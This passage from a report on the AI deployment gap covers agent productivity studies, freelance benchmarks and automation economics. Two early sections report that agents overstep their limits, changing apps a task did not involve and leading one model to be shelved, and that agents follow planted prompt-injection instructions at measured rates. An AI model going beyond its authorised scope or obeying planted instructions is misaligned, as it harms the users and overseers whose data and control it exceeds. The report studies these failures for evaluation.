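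The largest public test found a similar rate, about 3%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Andy Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

Developers reported progress during 2025. In August, when Anthropic introduced a version of Claude that works in a web browser, attacks in its tests succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% with them. In November, it reported about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards, though on a different test. But a single low rate can be misleading, because the success rate can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In another test of the same model, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63%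 with 100.

Lia and Dipta found that agents in 2026 followed a planted instruction in 19.5% of the runs in which they had read it, with the other kinds of trouble also present. The instructions, tasks and models all differed from those of 2025, so this doesn't show that agents have become easier to attack. When planted instructions were the only trouble, GPT-6 Astra's success rate stayed at about 91%, while that of GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same company, fell from 82% to 64%. On average, a planted instruction reduced the number of successes by 4% when it was in an email and by 24% when it was in a text message.

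Scale has not solved the problem by itself. Across 22 agents, Zou and colleagues found little connection between resistance to attack and a model's size, general ability or thinking time. Lia and Dipta likewise found no clear relation between how well models did on clean tasks and how much they lost when planted instructions were added. Longer thinking may still help a particular model. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, reports that when the same models were given more time to think, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, with some important exceptions. Keeping the model the same made this a cleaner test of thinking time, but the attackers in Zou and colleagues' competition could change their approach whenever an agent resisted, as real attackers can.

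The developers don't promise a complete solution. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". When Anthropic reported the 1% rate, it said this was still a meaningful risk and that no browser agent was immune. These statements are more credible because both companies sell agents and have good reason to sound optimistic.

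### Staying within the task

Even without an attacker, an agent can also do harm by going beyond what its user asked for, and this problem can get worse as agents become more capable. In Lia and Dipta's test, some tasks included a suggestion to change something in an app that the task didn't involve. When this was the only difficulty added, Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 92% to 47% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 97% to 53%. The three weakest models lost three points or less. Stronger agents read more of the messages around them, so they see more of these suggestions, and they are better able to carry them out.

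The Princeton results seem to point the other way, since newer models broke fewer rules. The results may differ because of what the agents could access. An airline agent has a short list of tools, nearly all of them relevant to its job. The agents in Lia and Dipta's test could write to any of the nine apps, and they had only the user's request to work out which ones to leave alone.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This fault is more serious in a more capable model, because an agent that can complete long tasks without help can also do more damage when it exceeds its scope.

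Restricting the agent's access would solve part of the problem, but the maker of a general-purpose model can't do this for every customer. Some customers will give the agent an employee's access, as PocketOS did, and rely on the model not to touch what it shouldn't.

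## Studies of AI in real work

Researchers chose most of the tasks in the tests so far. Employers care more about whether people get more of their own work done with AI. The best evidence on this comes from programmers, who took up AI early and whose tools record every change they make.

### METR's two trials

In the first half of 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks they needed to do on open-source projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but a speedup was unlikely. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought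 it had saved them 20%.

The same people worked with and without AI, so differences in skill between people can't explain the result. The trial doesn't show why AI slowed them down, because METR didn't compare different models or tools. The projects may be part of the reason. One participant, Domenic Denicola, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript. People who have maintained a project like that for years know why its odd pieces of code are there, and much of that knowledge isn't written down where a model could read it.

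METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed kept some jobs out of the study so they wouldn't risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

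This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI then saves 25% of the time. If the programmer keeps three of the jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 14%.

Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have made programmers less willing to do jobs without AI. Some also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

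The move from a slowdown to a probable speedup therefore can't be attributed to any one cause. Models had improved, and more programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The ten who returned probably had more practice with AI. The newcomers' projects included smaller and less mature ones, and the choice of jobs also changed.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by asking programmers how much AI helps them, but the first trial showed how wrong the answers can be. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result. Gains in speed and value can also differ. Salman and colleagues point out that workers may shift towards tasks that AI speeds up, in which case saving a lot of time on those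 tasks adds less to the value of what they produce.

### Passing tests and being accepted

An agent's code can pass every automated test and still need a lot of work. In August 2025, METR published a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from projects in the first trial. Its code passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use. Programmers would have needed an average of 26 minutes to finish the code that had passed, about a third of the time they needed to do the whole task themselves.

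In a larger METR study in March 2026, four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they also rejected about a third of the changes that people had originally made to fix the same problems. The agents had no chance to respond to criticism, as human contributors normally would, so the study doesn't show that they were unable to produce acceptable code.

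In METR's first study, the faults in the agent's work included missing documentation, too few new tests, bad formatting and code that was hard to read. Engineering can fix some of these easily. A standard program can correct the formatting, and the harness can keep the agent working until it has added tests and documentation. Making the code fit the project is harder, because many of a project's conventions are known only to its maintainers or recorded only in old discussions. Developers could give the agent past reviews to read, or train a model on them. But training that rewards a model only for passing tests won't teach it any of these things, however much computing power a laboratory uses.

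### A company that doubled its output

Researchers can avoid METR's recruitment problem by studying programmers who use AI as they please, but they lose random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can check before merging them. It did not limit spending on AI tools.

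The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In early 2025, the average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, the average had risen to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

AI may not have caused all of that increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and checked the change against colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%. These estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero, but the methods may understate an effect that grows over time.

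The developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet a target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests.

The gradual rise could mean that developers learned to use AI better, which would be a form of co-invention, or that the models improved, because Anthropic released several during the study. The researchers tried to separate the two by looking for a jump in output after each release. But they found an equally large jump when they ran the same test on August 2025, when there had been no release. So the data can't show how much of the gain came from better models.

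AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The company's newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, which may explain part of the difference. The result fits METR's first trial, in which programmers worked on mature projects.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19, which is still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

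Reviewers couldn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level by April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also grown, the number that no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The share on which reviewers left written comments fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

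This did not cause an obvious collapse in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The share of pull requests merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose by two-thirds. Their measures also miss faults that nobody has noticed, and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble.

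The study is good evidence that a company can get much more code from its programmers under favourable conditions, but it doesn't show that customers got twice as much useful software.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) come closer to measuring that. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

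The AI coding tools fell into three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding the second generation brought the increase to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. But the increase shrank at each stage between writing code and publishing software.

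| Output | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = no AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which every stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, the formula is

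output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of work arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort at this one, and both start at 1. If AI raises A to 2.8 and people do no more than before, output rises by 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are just for illustration, but the ceiling exists whatever the weights are, as long as the work still needs people.

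The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may have been of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them.

Counting releases could understate the benefit of AI, because each release may contain more improvements than before. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Developers chose when to adopt each tool, and some may have adopted one because they were about to start a busy period, although before adoption their output had not been rising faster than that of the matched developers. The study shows that gains shrink between coding and release. It is weaker evidence that human review in particular causes this, since planning, testing and marketing may also take as long as before.

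### When checking becomes the limit

The refund desk would face the same limit. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 drafts a month would take 333 hours, about the working time of two full-time employees, no matter how fast the model is.

The shop could spend less time checking refunds through engineering alone, without a better model. The agent could show the photograph, the order and the relevant rule on one screen, which would make each check quicker. The shop could also stop checking the safest refunds, much as the software company let some changes through once an AI reviewer had approved them.

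An AI reviewer is cheap, but it removes the limit only if it catches important mistakes. He and colleagues didn't measure how many faults the company's AI reviewers missed. A study of freelance work did compare AI reviewers with people, and the results were poor.

### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance site Upwork. The projects included architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's.

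When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The index now lists Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5's score is equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects, compared with six for Manus.

Engineering contributed to the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a new harness for the latest three models, with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget per project also rose from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same harness, so most of the difference between them probably comes from the model, though the larger budget may have helped. Nobody has published a test of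 the older models in the new harness, which would show how much the harness added.

Scale Labs gives the reasons evaluators rejected work that apparently came from the agents tested at launch. The shares add up to more than 100% because some projects had several faults.

| Reason for rejection | Share of failures | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality, such as childish drawings | 45.6% | Mainly a more capable model |
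| Missing or unfinished parts | 35.7% | A checklist, more time, a critic |
| Corrupt, empty or wrong files | 17.6% | A program that opens every file before delivery |
| Inconsistencies, such as a house that changes between views | 14.8% | A better model, or tools that draw every view from one 3D design |

Nearly half of these failures may not be part of the deployment gap, since an agent that can't draw well enough lacks the ability to do the work. When a file is missing, though, the agent may have been able to make it.

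Newer AI models still make mistakes that are hard to spot. One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but made it with an image generator when it should have used its 3D model. A reviewer had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to decide whether finished projects were acceptable, and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer choose between two agents. But a client who relied on it to approve finished work would often pay for work that a person would reject.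 AI reviewers may do better with code, because they can run it.

Models were no less likely to succeed on these projects when the work had taken a professional longer, unlike on METR's software tasks. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A model's time horizon for software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs it can do.

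The index could make agents look either better or worse than they would be in practice. It excludes work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. But a real client might ask for a correction instead of rejecting the work, and the agents had no chance to make corrections. Every human example was a success, so the index doesn't show how often freelancers fail.

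As on OSWorld 2.0, a low success rate makes each success expensive. If Fable 5 spent the full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable one would cost about $950, while the professionals charged $633 on average. The actual cost is lower because many projects cost less than the limit, but it doesn't include the cost of finding out which projects are acceptable.

### Customer service

The index leaves out some kinds of work, including customer service. The best independent evidence on customer service comes from *Generative AI at Work* (2025), in which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support workers at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, suggested replies, and the workers decided whether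 to send them.

Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced gained most, while the best became slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. The developers had trained the assistant to favour replies like those of the company's best workers, so engineering did a lot to make an old and fairly weak model useful. But the study tested only one assistant, so it can't show whether a larger model would have helped more. It also can't show whether the assistant could have worked alone, because workers could ignore its bad suggestions.

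Klarna, a Swedish payments company, gave its assistant more independence. In February 2024 it announced that the assistant had handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. It kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it claimed that the assistant was doing the work of 853 people.

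These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much work the assistant handled, not how well. A customer who gives up counts as one finished chat, and a customer who comes back twice with the same problem may count as three. To judge an unattended refund agent, the shop would need to know how many customers got the right refund the first time.

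## What firms and surveys report

Like Klarna, many companies use AI heavily with uncertain benefit. Economists have seen the same pattern with earlier technologies, some of which worked for decades before most firms earned much from them.

### Electric motors and office computers

In 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They supplied half about 20 years later. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used this history to explain why computers were adding so little to measured productivity. Electricity was also slow to reach homes, only 3% of which had electric light at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* in the newsletter fasterplease.

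At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the long shafts that carried power to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes two later stages. Owners divided the machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft, and finally gave every machine its own motor. This saved little energy. The larger gain came from rearranging the factory, because machines no longer had to stand along a shaft and owners could place them in the order of the work. An owner whose steam plant still ran well had little reason to make these changes before he needed a new building.

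Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, used records of individual manufacturers in North Carolina and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that didn't. A shop whose AI agent handles refunds by filling in the same forms in the same order as the staff did is like a factory that connected an electric motor to its old drive shaft and changed nothing else.

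The idea of co-invention comes from a similar study of computers. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, asked why large organisations were slow to replace mainframes with networks of smaller machines. Technologists in the late 1980s expected a quick change. Mainframe makers soon lost sales and market value, but corporate data centres at first kept adding mainframe capacity, though more slowly than before.

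Bresnahan and Greenstein tested the popular explanations with survey data on more than half of the large computing sites in the United States. They rejected the ideas that suppliers had locked in their customers and that computing departments had obstructed the change. The evidence pointed to the cost of co-invention, which was highest where a firm's software was complex or unusual. Packaged software couldn't easily lower that cost, and cheaper machines didn't help much either, because hardware took only a fifth to a quarter of a typical data centre's budget.

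Bresnahan told Stanford News that firms would take even longer to find the best uses for computers than for electric motors, because office work varies more between organisations. Language models could shorten the process, since they can read a firm's documents and write some of the connecting software. But these histories don't show that AI will eventually succeed. Economists study electricity because it succeeded, and many other technologies that started slowly never became successful.

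### The productivity J-curve

In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain how a useful technology can make productivity appear to fall. Employees who retrain, clean up records or redesign procedures are building something of lasting value, but the accounts usually show only their wages.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. The company moves ten of them from their normal work to reorganising around AI in the first year, and five in the second. In the table, the value of this reorganisation work is what they would otherwise have produced.

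| Year | Employees reorganising | Gain per employee still producing | Measured output | Unmeasured investment | True output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | None | $10.0 million | None | $10.0 million |
| 1 | 10 | None | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 5 | 4% | $9.88 million | $0.52 million | $10.4 million |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | $11.0 million | None | $11.0 million |

The company's measured productivity drops by 10% in the first year, although everyone is working as productively as before. By the third year it is 10% above its starting point, but the figures now overstate the company's productivity because they leave out the $1.52 million of work that produced the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that, with such investments in computing included, American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than in the official figures.

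However, a company whose reorganisation will never pay off also has disappointing profits in the first year, so such profits are compatible with the J-curve but aren't evidence for it. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same firms for several years and see whether those that invested early become more profitable than the rest.

### The capability overhang

OpenAI attributes part of the delay to how people use its products. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. A worker who never tries a feature that works well adds to this overhang. The deployment gap is different, and a worker encounters it when they try a feature and get wrong answers. If that worker then gives up, the two workers may look the same in usage records.

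OpenAI measured the overhang by counting reasoning tokens, the text that a model generates while working out an answer. On the $20-a-month Plus plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. The heavier user used almost three times as many per message, and the rest of the gap came from sending more messages. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Even among active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used reasoning.

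These figures show that use is uneven, but they don't show how much value people are missing. The 95th percentile of almost any activity is far above the median, and a florist who needs one letter a week may already have all the help she wants. A model can also use thousands of tokens on a question and get it wrong. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy. It also has a commercial interest in the diagnosis because it sells the tokens. Much of the document promotes its services to governments.

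In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, talk of a capability gap is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks clear product-market fit. A company has product-market fit when its product meets an obvious need.

Training and encouragement should help a lot if OpenAI is right, and much less if Evans is. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2023 and 2024. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots and invested in them, more people used them and found them useful at work. This favours OpenAI's account, at least for offices. But users saved only about 3% of their working time on average, and the researchers found almost no effect on earnings or recorded hours. The surveys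 also predate the wide use of agents. Evans was writing mainly about the public, most of whom don't pay for ChatGPT, so he could be right about them.

#### Use and revenue

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (August 2026) reports that the 10% of client firms with the heaviest use generated 8.3 times as much output per user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. Agents produce far more text than chatbots, so a firm moves up this ranking when it adopts them, whether or not their work is any good. In a given week, 21% of users at the leading firms worked with connections between the model and their firm's own data and tools, compared with 9% at typical firms.

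The companion paper, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), found no statistically significant link between how intensively public companies used ChatGPT and their revenue per employee. The revenue figures date from before the companies adopted ChatGPT, so the result can't show whether using it raised revenue per employee. Fortune clarified this point in its newsletter on the paper, *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026). At most, the result suggests that companies with high revenue per employee didn't go on to use ChatGPT much more than other adopters did, but the researchers consider the estimate too imprecise for a strong conclusion.

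Forlini's main complaint still holds, because OpenAI has not published what happened to revenue afterwards. All five authors were OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

The paper has some indirect evidence for co-invention. Companies that had spent more per employee on sales, management and administration by 2021 were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise later, perhaps because they were better at reorganising work. The link weakened and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out technology and other sectors that spend heavily on research.

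### What surveys of firms and users find

The share of firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In late 2025 it broadened the question from use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function. The share that answered yes rose from about 10% to about 17%, mostly because of the new wording. Firms that use AI can also use it narrowly. In a nationally representative US survey described by TechInformed, nearly 60% of the firms that used AI had it in only one to three business functions.

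The effect of AI on profit is harder to survey. McKinsey, a consultancy, questioned 1,993 people in 105 countries in mid-2025. Of these, 88% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, but only 23% said it was scaling an agent anywhere in the business. Asked about operating profit, 39% said AI had affected it, and most of them put the effect below 5%. These are opinions rather than audited accounts, and many respondents probably could not separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects profit.

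Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). A quarter had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into regular use. Respondents named a lack of skills among workers as the biggest barrier. Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026* adds that agents struggle with older software, firms lack rules for supervising them, and nearly half of organisations had trouble making their data searchable and reusable.

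Users give a different answer. In December 2025, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask more than 80,000 Claude users about their hopes and worries, and they named unreliability more often than any other concern, including jobs. These users were volunteers, and they were talking about AI in their lives as a whole rather than a firm's projects. But they had used the product themselves, and Chatterji and colleagues found that executives sent fewer messages than other active users in the same firm.

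The table sorts these barriers by what seems most likely to remove them.

| Barrier | Most promising remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | Scale, plus engineered checks | Deciding how many mistakes are acceptable |
| Data that nobody can find or reuse | Engineering | Keeping the records in order afterwards |
| Older software | Engineering, or models that can operate a screen | Deciding what the agent may change |
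| Lack of skills | Reorganisation, mainly training | Less need for training as interfaces improve |
| No rules for supervising agents | Reorganisation | Someone still has to accept liability |
| No obvious use | A different product | Some people may simply not need one |

OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) claims that organisational readiness has replaced models and tools as the main constraint. The report draws on usage records and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, but heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* points out that OpenAI didn't disclose those companies' size or origin. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the failures of much newer agents in Lia and Dipta's tests.

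The barriers also overlap. An employee who doesn't trust an agent may need training, or may have noticed that it makes mistakes. If she has noticed mistakes, training her to trust it would be the wrong remedy. Consultancies sell reorganisation and AI labs sell models, so neither is well placed to judge which problem is more common.

### The failed-pilot statistics

The best-known figure on AI projects, that 95% of them fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at MIT. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They reported that 60% of organisations had looked into task-specific AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

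The 95% therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, 5 out of 20, or 25%, succeeded. About 50% of organisations had piloted general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 40% had gone on to use them, a success rate of 80%. The researchers describe the figures as only directionally accurate. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations they interviewed, it represents two or three organisations. NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends systems that remember and learn, as agents are supposed to.

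Older versions of the claim are no better supported. Many articles attribute to Gartner, a research firm, the finding that 85% of AI projects fail. Gartner's figure was a 2018 forecast that 85% would "deliver erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or teams, which is different from failing. In 2024, the research organisation RAND wrote that more than 80% fail "by some estimates", and people now often cite RAND as the source of the number. RAND itself interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, who most often blamed leaders for misunderstanding or miscommunicating the problem that AI was supposed to solve, though managers might have given other reasons.

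S&P Global ran a better survey in 2025, with about 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe. The share of companies that had abandoned most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. This is a sign of trouble, though companies were also starting more projects, and cheaper ones.

Running pilots can make sense even if most of them fail. If a pilot costs $50,000 and a success is worth $1 million, a company that runs ten pilots and succeeds once has doubled its money. None of these surveys tested why the failed pilots failed or whether a newer model would succeed at the same job, which are the questions that matter for the deployment gap.

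### Engineers inside client firms

AI companies have responded by sending engineers to work inside their clients' businesses. These "forward-deployed engineers" connect the model to the client's systems and build tests from its real cases. Palantir, a data-analysis company, popularized the role, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both copied it. The Financial Times reported that monthly advertisements for such jobs rose by more than 800% between January and September 2025. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both set up separate deployment businesses with investment firms as partners.

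This is schlep in Cotra and Piper's sense, done by the supplier at the customer's site. It suggests that the laboratories don't expect a better model to make this work unnecessary soon. But even if they did expect that, they would want the revenue in the meantime, as with training for office skills. The engineers may also learn things that their employer can build into its products.

If the laboratories are turning their work for clients into a product, new clients should need less of it than earlier ones did. Suppose the first retailer needs an engineer for a year, at a cost of $300,000. If the tenth needs one for only a month, at $25,000, the laboratory has turned most of the work into a product. If the tenth still needs a year, the laboratory is running a consultancy and can grow only as fast as it hires. Bresnahan and Greenstein's results give some reason to expect that firms with unusual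 systems will keep needing that much work. The laboratories haven't published figures that would show which is happening.

### When a gap is not worth closing

A firm may know how to use AI for a task and still be right not to, if the savings are too small to justify the cost. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, give the example of a bakery where five bakers spend 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A computer vision system could do this, but the bakers earn $48,000 each, so it would save only about $14,000 a year.

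Svanberg and colleagues took their engineering costs from an earlier project, which cost $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. They also considered a "bare-bones" version, with free data and computing and a small team, that would cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, with future costs discounted at 5% a year, the engineering costs about $2.9 million for the full version and $720,000 for the bare-bones one.

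We can apply the same costs to the refund desk, assuming staff cost $25 an hour and handle 10,000 refunds a month at six minutes each. If they check every draft and the agent is wrong in 30% of cases, as in the earlier example, the average refund takes 3.8 minutes.

| Job | Labour saved per year | Value over five years | Worth $2.9 million? | Worth $720,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery inspection | $14,000 | $64,000 | No | No |
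| Refunds, with every draft checked | $110,000 | $500,000 | No | No |
| Refunds, with no checks | $300,000 | $1.4 million | No | Yes |

The real costs of a refund agent would differ, and the last row leaves out the cost of wrong refunds. But the example shows how reliability and the cost of engineering interact, since at the lower price the project pays for itself only if the agent can work unattended.

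Svanberg and colleagues estimated that 23% of the pay for visual tasks AI could do across the American economy goes to tasks that firms would find worth automating. Cutting engineering costs by 80%, with everything else unchanged, raised the share to no more than 33%, and the bare-bones version raised it to only 49%. So even if AI did most of its own engineering, many tasks in small firms would still not be worth automating.

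Sharing a system would make a much bigger difference. If one system could do each task for the whole economy, 88% would be worth automating. About 45 bakeries could share the full engineering cost of the inspection system, and six refund desks could share the cost of an agent even if staff checked every draft. But the supplier would have to find those customers and persuade them to buy, and the system would have to suit all of them. If the six shops had different returns policies, the supplier might have to repeat much of the engineering for each one.

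These estimates cover computer vision in 2023, and their engineering costs come from a single case study. Language models transfer more easily between tasks, and a firm can rent one instead of building it, so the fixed cost is often far lower now. Svanberg and colleagues also counted only systems that fully replace a person at a task, which excludes systems that draft work for a person to check, the way most firms start.

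*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, models firms that each choose how accurate a vision system to pay for, with people doing whatever the system can't. Good accuracy was fairly cheap, but near-perfect accuracy could cost orders of magnitude more, so firms often did best by settling for less accuracy and automating only part of the work. Single firms could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for visual tasks, mostly through partial automation. Because the two studies model automation differently, the lower figure doesn't mean that the prospects got worse after 2024.

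Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. For a shop, that would mean letting the agent handle the easy refunds and paying people indefinitely to handle the rest. But the result depends on what accuracy costs. If a laboratory improves a general model for millions of customers at once, the shop gets the extra accuracy without paying for it alone, and should automate more of the work.
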